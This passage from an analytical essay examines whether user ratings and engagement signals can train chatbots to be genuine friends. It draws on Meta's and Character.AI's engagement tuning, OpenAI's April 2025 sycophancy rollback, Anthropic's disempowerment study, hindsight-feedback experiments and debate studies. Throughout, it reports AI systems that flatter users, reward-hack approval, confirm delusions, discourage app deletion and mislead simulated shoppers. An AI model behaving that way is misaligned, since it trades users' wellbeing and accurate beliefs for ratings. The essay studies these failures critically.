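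The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. One reply it scored highly ended, "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." A lonely person might well give that reply a heart regardless of who or what was supposed to love them.

### Social reward hacking

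In AI safety, reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A cleaning robot that earns points for clearing up mess might learn to knock over vases so that it has more to clean. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems that people form relationships with. It defines social reward hacking as an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions, gaining short-term rewards at the expense of the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. The rewards could be longer conversations, personal disclosures or higher ratings.

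A companion chatbot can change the person who rates it. If it tells a user every evening that it understands her better than her sister does, she may come to believe it and look forward to hearing it. Her ratings would then rise even if the replies stayed the same. If the developer collected more ratings from her to correct the problem, they would come from someone the chatbot had already influenced.

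Kirk and colleagues' examples include chatbots that learn to flatter users because users approve of it, and Replika companions that discouraged users from deleting the app. They think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognize and guard against a swindler.

Meta's farewells are a clear case of ordinary reward hacking. It is harder to call them social reward hacking, because Meta didn't show that they changed what users wanted or did them lasting harm. Chai's results don't show either effect. The four-week trial comes closer, since some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, but it found no measurable harm from friendliness. There is good evidence that companies can raise such rewards, some evidence that friendly chatbots change what people want, and much less evidence that the two together have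 harmed people's wellbeing.

Kirk and colleagues hold that the user's perception mainly defines a relationship with an AI, and that whether the AI reciprocates is largely irrelevant. Their complaint about social reward hacking concerns what the relationship does to the user, so it also differs from a complaint about counterfeit friendship. On their view, Clara's letters might be harmless, though her friendship would still be counterfeit.

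### What other companion companies have disclosed

The most detailed recent account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Meta. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much active users interacted with them. In week-long live tests, the best versions raised the first measure by 8.8% and the second by 19.4%.

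Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies for how engaging they were. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but judged them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes were common, so the thumbs-up prediction favoured flattery. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to clarifying questions, so the prediction favoured long-winded replies over questions. Meta kept the two predictions as extra scores for choosing among candidate replies, and used the chosen replies as training examples.

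Engagement among active users still fell by 2.9% when Meta released the twelfth version, and emoji use had also shot up. A reward model based on user conversations had scored its replies above the earlier version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but one based on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This is a sensible precaution against a reward model that predicts engagement badly, but it doesn't help users who would be better off engaging less.

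Character.AI has disclosed less about its methods. In 2023 its co-founder Noam Shazeer said that owning the whole system let the company "pull in lots of user data as feedback" (Shazeer and Wang, 2023, in *Universally Accessible Intelligence*). In a 2024 statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, the company said it would use other companies' models more and put more resources into post-training. Pinkston (2025) reported that the company was using community feedback to evaluate and optimize new models, and that this had increased engagement. Blockchain News described "reinforcement learning based on user feedback" as part of the safety and alignment process for Character.AI's Kaiju models.

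In May 2026, after users complained that its Pipsqueak 2 model was repetitive and overdramatic, Character.AI released a temporary alternative and said it would move the best parts into the main model after gathering feedback (PiunikaWeb (2026)). This shows that users' opinions shape the product, but not that their ratings go straight into a reward model, because "feedback" can mean stars, regenerated replies or forum complaints.

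Nie and colleagues call the methods of both Character.AI and Replika opaque, but Replika's chief executive has been more open about what the product is meant to be. Kirk and colleagues quote her asking how anyone could not fall in love with something that is always there and "never criticises you". Such a companion would not have told the woman that her sister had a point. A reward model trained on regenerated replies could also teach a chatbot to avoid criticism, even if nobody intended it.

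New laws on companion chatbots mostly concern disclosure and crises. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors to take breaks. New York has a similar law on reminders and crises. Neither law restricts which user reactions a company may train on. Disclosure may not improve the labels much, judging by the experiment with warning banners.

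### Which features of friendship each signal can detect

User ratings and engagement carry some information about friendship. Friends pay attention to each other, remember what matters and spend time together, and users often notice when a chatbot fails to do these things.

| Signal | What it could detect | What it could not detect |
|---|---|---|
| The chat continues | Attention to what she just wrote, and time spent together | Concern for her, or whether it would have been kinder to let her go |
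| She doesn't regenerate the reply | Consistency, and memory of what she has said | The value of honest criticism that she doesn't want to hear |
| High stars | That she liked a particular reply | Loyalty over time, or whether the advice worked |
| A heart | That she felt warmth or support just then | Whether anything felt warmth towards her, or whether a comforting claim was true |
| She returns after 30 days | A lasting habit of spending time together | Whether fondness, boredom or loneliness brought her back |

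Combining the signals would give a fuller picture of her side of the relationship but reveal little more about the chatbot's side, because each signal records how she reacted to words on a screen.

Some of the signals also penalize things a good friend would do. If the chatbot tells a user an unwelcome truth, she may regenerate the response, and if it tells her late at night to go to bed, the chat ends. These errors are predictable and run in one direction, as the argument about counterfeits requires. How common they are depends on how often a good friend would do such things, so they may hardly matter in a light conversation about films.

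### The case that it is only entertainment

The companies can answer that they aren't trying to build friends in Aristotle's sense. Shazeer called AI friends "just entertainment" and asked what standard people hold comic books to. Irvine and colleagues likewise say a social chatbot's purpose is to be engaging and entertaining. Novelists also use cliffhangers to keep people reading, and nobody considers those counterfeit.

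This is a good defence for amusement, because the user is the authority on whether she was amused. If she treats the chatbot as a character in a story, Chai's label is reasonable for the good she wants.

Beauchamp also told Latent Space that "you can't cheat consumers", because someone who is bored with Chai can switch to Character.AI the same day. He prefers human feedback to tests that researchers design because he thinks people know what they want. An adult who keeps returning for a month has shown a preference by spending her time, and this deserves more weight than a single thumbs-up. It would be arrogant to assume that she is deluded or has nothing better to do just because her companion is software.

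But both men also describe the products as more than entertainment. Shazeer spoke of billions of lonely people and a "massive unmet need". Beauchamp recalled that hardly anyone wanted his early news and recipe chatbots. His first success was a therapist chatbot, whose 20 users spent an average of 20 minutes with it. He said that people who talk to an AI don't feel sad and lonely, and "feel like you actually have a friend". Unlike a comic book, a chatbot can offer therapy and reply to a user who mentions her father's illness. Some users may want only a story, but others seem to want what a friend or a therapist provides, and the same label covers them all.

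Competition doesn't fix this, because customers, like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, can only switch based on what they notice. Beauchamp worries about shallow improvements even for entertainment. He said he could make any model 20% funnier by training it to swear, and wondered whether that counted as quality.

Retention probably reflects some real value, but it can't show which kind or how much. With Chai's best reward model, 13 of every 100 new users might stay, including three who would have left without it. Those three may have stayed because the stories got better, in which case the training served them well. Or they may have been lonely people who would otherwise have looked for company elsewhere, since the app records the same message on day 30 in either case.

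## Ratings and incidents from general-purpose assistants

People use assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly for practical tasks, but also ask about quarrels, illnesses and whether to leave a partner. OpenAI has described the effects of using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward for ChatGPT, and Anthropic has compared users' ratings of Claude with what happened in the conversations.

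### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used by default. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user mockingly suggested opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI began to withdraw the new version on 28 April.

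OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, for example for correctness, safety or how much users like it, and the developers decide how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

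Adding a new signal can weaken an old one without changing any of the old one's scores. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on thumbs ratings. If the thumbs ratings have a tenth of the total weight, the honest reply leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. If they have four tenths, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points. With β = 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to give either reply would end up giving the honest one about 1,100 times as often as the flattering one in the first case, and the flattering one about 7 times as often as the honest one in the second.

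OpenAI shipped the thumbs signal together with other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. The share due to ratings is therefore unknown, and there may not be a single correct figure. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.3 points. Any two changes leave the honest reply 0.1 points ahead, but all three put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead. Leaving out any one change would prevent the problem, so all of the blame could be assigned to any of the three.

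Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, reported a simpler diagnosis from teams at OpenAI, who concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the late-March version that OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't explain what was wrong in March. However, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how the company shapes its models, so ratings may have influenced the March version in some other way.

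### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and ran a live A/B test on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to a handful. They reported that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

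Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. In both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and gave the favourable user data more weight than the testers' concerns. OpenAI later said that launching the model was the wrong decision.

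Approval had therefore influenced the update twice, first as a reward during training and then in helping OpenAI choose HH from the remaining candidates. That choice was a form of best-of-N selection applied to whole models, which a company can do without training on ratings. Approval is also a poor check on a model trained to please. If users' liking for flattery made the model flatter them, it would also make the test results look good. The expert testers could notice the problem because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles as well as their own taste.

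The public reaction suggests that people can recognize counterfeit praise. OpenAI's most vocal users complained right away. They may have been unusually critical, but they could also post their conversations and read other people's, which someone rating a single reply can't do. One compliment might be deserved, but a user has much better reason to doubt it after learning that the same chatbot praised soggy cereal. After the complaints, OpenAI withdrew only the worst version. The March model's milder sycophancy seems to have drawn less protest, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using that model.

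The New York Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases don't measure the effect of the thumbs signal, because they were not confined to the few days when HH was in use, and a list of cases can't show how many would have happened with a different chatbot.

### What OpenAI did about user feedback

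After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025, it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI did not explain the new measure or how much it counts in either statement.

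Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target, since people may tire of flattery. But it is still the user's own impression. If ChatGPT persuaded the woman that her sister was to blame for their quarrel, she might be satisfied with that advice for years.

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, against the problem more directly, by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* reports significant advances in minimizing sycophancy. *Egy korszak véget ér*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, gives the company's figures. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%, and early measurements of real use showed falls of 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. So a developer that knows what to look for can greatly reduce a fault that approval encourages, at least by its own measure.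 Swapping the labels on refusals of toxic requests also worked because the developers knew what to look for.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* described work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced replies falling short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. The standard for that behaviour came from experts rather than users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also added a set of tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

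But users' approval still influenced the product. Some people found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an announcement that the company was making the model warmer in response to feedback, with touches like "Good question". In the announcement, the company also said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

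Warmth is not a fault in itself, and the people who missed the old model had lost something they valued. But warmth can become a small counterfeit. If the chatbot says "Good question" to nearly everyone, the boy who asked about the sky learns nothing about his question from hearing it.

Outsiders may eventually learn more about the part ratings played. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena in June 2026 for records on topics including sycophancy and user retention.

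### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

Anthropic's study, published in January 2026, covers ordinary use instead of one bad release. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves a person with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly looked for the potential for each kind of distortion:

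| What may be distorted | The potential for distortion | A sign that distortion happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a doubtful belief, fails to challenge it or supplies false information | The user adopts the false belief or acts on it |
| Value judgments | The user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, or who is a bad person | The user regrets having relied on Claude's judgment |
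| Actions | The user hands over personal decisions, or sends personal messages that Claude wrote | The user regrets the action or says it wasn't really theirs |

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small version of Claude filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger version rated the remaining 110,000 or so from "none" to "severe". The researchers then read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

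Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually formed false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard these as lower bounds because people who regret an action may never return to tell Claude.

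Claude seldom invented facts in the conversations with potential for distorted beliefs. More often it agreed with what the user already thought, or was too precise about something it couldn't know. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. A chatbot that told the woman her sister was jealous would fit this pattern, since it would have heard only one side and never met the sister.

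In the worst cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution, or users' claims to be prophets. When a conversation had at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common if the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Someone who sees the chatbot as a good friend may therefore be more willing to accept its explanations.

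### Which conversations users liked

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

When there were signs that the distortion had happened, ratings were well below average if users had acted against their values or relied on a judgment they later rejected. But ratings stayed above average if users had adopted false beliefs.

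The last of these results matters most for the argument about counterfeits. Someone who sends her former partner a message that Claude wrote may get an angry reply within the hour, and if she comes back to complain, her thumbs-down will reflect the advice's effect. Regret of this kind might also supply better labels. Someone who has come to believe that her neighbours are spying on her gets no such correction. She may feel that things finally make sense, as they do after a good explanation, and she will probably rate the conversation accordingly. Most users who had acted on false beliefs showed no regret, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships, so asking them for more ratings would only have produced more positive labels for the same mistake.

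Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They looked for regret as a sign of distorted actions, and people who have just expressed regret are likely to click thumbs-down. The signs of false belief included users saying that Claude had opened their eyes, and grateful people are likely to click thumbs-up. Users who came to believe something false or regretted a message without saying so would have been harder to find. The ratings therefore may not represent all misled users, but a group of people whom Claude had apparently misled did rate it well.

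### Other explanations for the high ratings

The comparison doesn't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. Suppose people with relationship problems give a thumbs-up to 85% of replies that take their side and would give one to 90% of replies that gently disagreed. The flattering conversations would still be rated above the 79.8% average, even though flattery had lowered their ratings. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subject areas, so the subject of a conversation alone doesn't explain it, but the kind of person who asks for validation might. That explanation is less likely for flattery, because people in the controlled experiments on quarrels rated sycophantic replies higher.

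Timing could also explain part of the difference. About 77% of users' ratings were thumbs-up between October 2024 and April 2025, and about 83% were afterwards. The potential for distortion also became more common. If it was three times as common in the later months, conversations with that potential would be about 81% positive, 1.4 points above the average, even if distortion had no effect on ratings.

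Sharma and colleagues don't know why both rose. The increase in distortion roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models but was gradual, and it also occurred within the riskiest subject areas. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing personal troubles, or different people may have started rating answers. As Claude got better at programming, fewer people may have reported bad code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. The people who rate answers are a small, self-selected group, and they may do so mainly when an answer is very good or very bad.

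The AI classifier also made mistakes. One person checked it by rating 50 conversations on seven scales, and the classifier gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is respectable agreement on a vague question, but severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate would matter. Wrongly marking 1 harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe for distorted beliefs would account for about 500 of the roughly 1,140 cases in the sample, and a check of 50 conversations could easily miss errors that rare. The low ratings for distorted value judgments deserve less trust because the researchers found no clear examples to test the classifier on.

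Random classification mistakes would usually make the ratings look more ordinary, because they mix unaffected conversations in with the distorted ones. A biased classifier could make the ratings look less ordinary. If it tended to label conversations as sycophantic when the user sounded delighted, the labeled conversations would have good ratings whether or not Claude had misled anybody.

### A preference model that didn't favour distortion

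Another experiment in the same paper counts against the argument. It used a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers this model scored highest did not make disempowering answers more common, as it should have if people's liking for such answers had strongly shaped the model.

Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations with Claude's help, selecting ones especially likely to elicit a disempowering answer. A user might ask Claude to confirm a conspiracy theory, judge someone's character or decide whether to end a relationship. The researchers drew 32 answers to each conversation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another version of Claude judged which answers were disempowering. As the preference model chose from more answers, up to all 32, the share of its choices that were disempowering did not change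 substantially.

A sizeable preference for disempowering answers should have been visible. For example, if 30% of the answers were disempowering and the model scored them half a standard deviation higher on average, choosing the best of 32 would have raised their share to about 54%, assuming the scores followed bell curves of equal spread.

The most hopeful explanation is that Anthropic's preference model learned from better labels than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It was designed to favor honesty and harmlessness, not just to predict which conversations users would enjoy. If so, developers can avoid much of the problem by changing what they ask raters to judge, or who the raters are. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the researchers didn't train a second preference model on users' ratings and compare the two.

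Two opposite tendencies might also have cancelled out. The preference model could have given lower scores to answers that endorsed conspiracy theories and higher scores to answers that told people what to do. It did favour directive answers in some of the published examples. In one, a tired user who has a report due and hasn't had lunch asks Claude to decide what to do next. Both answers say to eat and then go back to the report, but one gives orders, while the other adds that the user knows the situation better and asks what sounds doable. The preference model gave the orders 0.84 and the gentler answer −0.14. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the orders about 73% of the time.

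That example doesn't seem like much of a counterfeit. The user asked for a decision and got sensible advice that many good friends would also have given. Sharma and colleagues suggest that high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer to others. Some of what they count as disempowering may therefore be genuine help, and favouring it isn't necessarily an error in a preference model.

The AI judge was also noisy. The researchers found that it sometimes classified two answers differently for no apparent reason, and sometimes because only one included a phrase such as "but you know best". If many of its classifications were close to random, even a clearly biased preference model would have looked neutral.

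Choosing from 32 answers is also a fairly weak form of optimization. If a model gives a particular kind of disempowering answer 1% of the time, about 72% of such batches won't contain one for the preference model to choose. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can make a rare answer more common over many rounds, as it did with the therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use.

Even if the neutral result holds under stronger training, a model that already tended to tell people their sisters were jealous would keep doing so at about the same rate, unless some other part of its training discouraged it.

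## Tests of delayed, informed and reflective judgment

A rater who preferred the sea answer might have chosen differently after watching the boy try to use it, after looking up the colour of the sky over the Sahara, or after thinking for another ten minutes. Each change corrects a different mistake. Delay lets her see what an answer leads to, and information gives her facts that were already true when she judged. Reflection gives her time to work out what follows from the facts she already has and how much they matter to her.

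### Rating after the outcome

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how the advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a chatbot can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by raising the rater's hopes. They propose hindsight feedback, in which people rate the advice after seeing its real or simulated consequences.

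Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation and s the actual state of the world. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts as someone in state z would. The foresight value and the hindsight value average this utility over different beliefs about the world:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s, z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[EU(s, z)]$$

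The beliefs b are the user's own, which the chatbot has just influenced. P_W comes from a world model, a program that simulates what happens next without access to what the chatbot told her. Her state of mind appears in both formulas because the chatbot's words still affect what she does.

Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. One set has a 20% chance of being suitable, but the chatbot assures her that it is, and she buys it 95% sure. The foresight value, based on her belief, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The hindsight value, based on the actual chance, is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest reply that leads her to buy nothing is worth 0 on both measures, so the false assurance scores higher than the honest reply in immediate ratings but lower in hindsight ratings.

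Simulated outcomes remove the incentive to raise false hopes even if the simulator is inaccurate, because nothing the chatbot tells the user can change the simulator's estimate. If the simulator wrongly estimated the chance at 40%, the false assurance would still lose, at −0.2. But if it estimated the chance at 60%, training would favour persuading people to buy that set, and a chatbot could learn to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates.

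### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on a simulated shop. A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions or dishwashers, and has one firm requirement. The chatbot can see eight features of each product, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

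After reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, a small Llama model had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of its simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave lower satisfaction, 0.41, but higher utility, 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model served as its own, less accurate simulator.

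Customers in these runs learned only about the product they had bought, not about the alternatives. In one example, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer wanted, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, since the racks were adjustable. The purchase scored 770/950, or about 0.81, but even afterwards the customer could not see the 0.19 lost by overpaying.

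The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
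| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer comparing the chatbots by their first ratings would have found almost no difference. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of the honest chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other about 49% of the time before the outcome and 71% after it. The corresponding reward gap would rise from slightly below zero to about 0.90.

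These people judged the finished chatbots, but the training labels came from a larger Llama model, which played both the customer and the simulator. To check this model, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with majorities only three quarters of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of matching all ten. The participants were also only pretending to shop, and lost nothing if the television was the wrong one.

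Somebody can check the result of a purchase. The result of an explanation can often be checked too, because a simulator could show a rater how the boy answers a question about deserts next week. For advice about the quarrel, the simulator would have to predict how the woman's sister will react, without direct information about her. Claude most often misled users about this kind of thing, what another person was thinking or feeling.

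Friendship is even harder to test this way, because a simulation could show the woman chatting happily with her companion a year from now, and Clara's letters would have passed the same test. Someone would have to decide in advance which events reveal a false friend, such as the letters stopping when the money stops, and have a reason to think those events are likely.

Waiting also takes longer for some goods than for others. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N periods beyond the present one, later events can change the comparison between two policies by at most

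$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where each period is worth between r_min and r_max, and γ is the weight each period has relative to the one before. Suppose the periods are months, each worth between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. A rating after one month leaves up to 9 of the 10 possible points undecided. After 13 months up to 2.5 are undecided, and after about three years 0.2. A television reveals nearly everything in the first month. A friendship may not be tested until someone falls ill.

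### Evidence, verdicts and arguments

Raters don't always have to wait to learn what they need to know, because much of it is already true and an AI assistant can help them find it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes invent problems. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how much the results depend on what the assistant shows.

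Paid raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority vote was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI produced 89.3% accuracy, higher than either achieved alone.

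The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. Only one clearly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It was among the simplest, showing raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's undisclosed verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the AI was right, but they had started to defer to it and did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

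When several evidence-assisted raters voted on each difficult sentence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. But in a later round, after practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set to 82.7%, the evidence no longer helped, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant only once may therefore keep using it after it has begun to make the labels worse.

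Raters who do their own research can also make mistakes if they start from the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

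The freelancers ended up right about 74% of the time, and those with an AI-written checklist did no better. Always agreeing with GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing its answers scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. The boy's parents could make this mistake with the sea answer, since they would easily confirm that water reflects light and that the sea is often blue.

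### Hearing both sides

An ordinary chatbot gives its answer without an opponent to challenge it. In a debate, two copies of an AI system defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Proponents of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using questions about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Across five experiments with 507 people, about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

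The debate group started below chance, which left it more room to improve, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is only slightly above chance. The change would still matter for training. If raters split in these proportions over a pair of answers, the false answer's reward would be 0.35 points higher than the other's before the debate and 0.31 points lower after it. When several judges voted after the debate, with confident judges' votes given more weight, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss it before voting did not improve accuracy further.

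Language models made less reliable judges. Debate helped GPT-5.2 but appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. In panels of copies of the same model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, while panels of different models showed the opposite tendency. A developer can't assume that adding AI judges will cancel out errors, particularly if the judges are all the same model.

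Debate also seems safer than a single adviser for people who stay wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment on COVID-19 claims in which judges with mainstream views who remained mistaken became 20.0% more confident after hearing one adviser, but only 9.9% more confident after a debate. Jain and colleagues, however, found that a one-round debate did not help their fact-checkers, who could already search the web and may have ignored the debate.

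All these experiments used questions with known answers, which is close enough to the real case for the boy's question. An assistant could show an annotator a photograph of a blue sky over a desert and let her draw the conclusion. Telling her that the sea answer is wrong would be less useful, because she might then accept the assistant's verdict on a question it had misunderstood.

Different information might change the woman's mind about her companion. Someone could tell her that the app generated 16 replies and sent the one that people were most likely to answer, which would be a little like telling her about Clara's payments. She might reasonably trust the warmth of the reply less, but whether anything felt concern for her would remain an open question. If two debaters argued about it, there would be no answer key to show which of them had helped her judge better.

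### What a better-informed self would want

Peter Railton proposed a philosophical theory of reflection in "Facts and Values" (1986). On his account, a person's good consists in what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. The ideal version advises the actual person and doesn't simply impose its own tastes. If the boy who has just asked why the sky is blue had a physics degree, he might like to spend the evening on scattering equations, but he would recommend something else to his actual self.

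The theory explains how people can be wrong about their own good without making anyone else the authority on it. If the woman would regret relying on a chatbot once she knew everything about it, her thumbs-up tonight was a mistake by her own standards. The theory also gives developers an attractive target, since they could try to predict the ideal adviser's ratings instead of collecting actual ones.

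It is hard to specify who the adviser is. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel objected that a person may have different ideal advisers at different times, and that these may disagree. He also doubted that any one adviser could know what every possible life is like, because some experiences have to be lived to be understood, and living one life changes how the next one feels. Someone who had been a nun and then a soldier would not know how soldiering feels to someone who has never been a nun. An adviser who forgot each life before trying the next would still have to compare them all at the end, and it isn't obvious that a human mind could do this and remain recognizably the same person.

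Sobel also worried that an adviser who had known much richer lives might regard the person's actual life as hardly worth living. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that so much information could change someone's personality until the adviser's opinions had no more claim on her than a stranger's.

A defender of ideal advisers can adopt a more modest version of the theory. People often judge better after learning one relevant fact and sleeping on it, and they can regret a purchase without having experienced every possible life. This version is good enough for many decisions, but it helps less when the experience being judged changes the person judging it, as companionship can.

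### A user who still says friend

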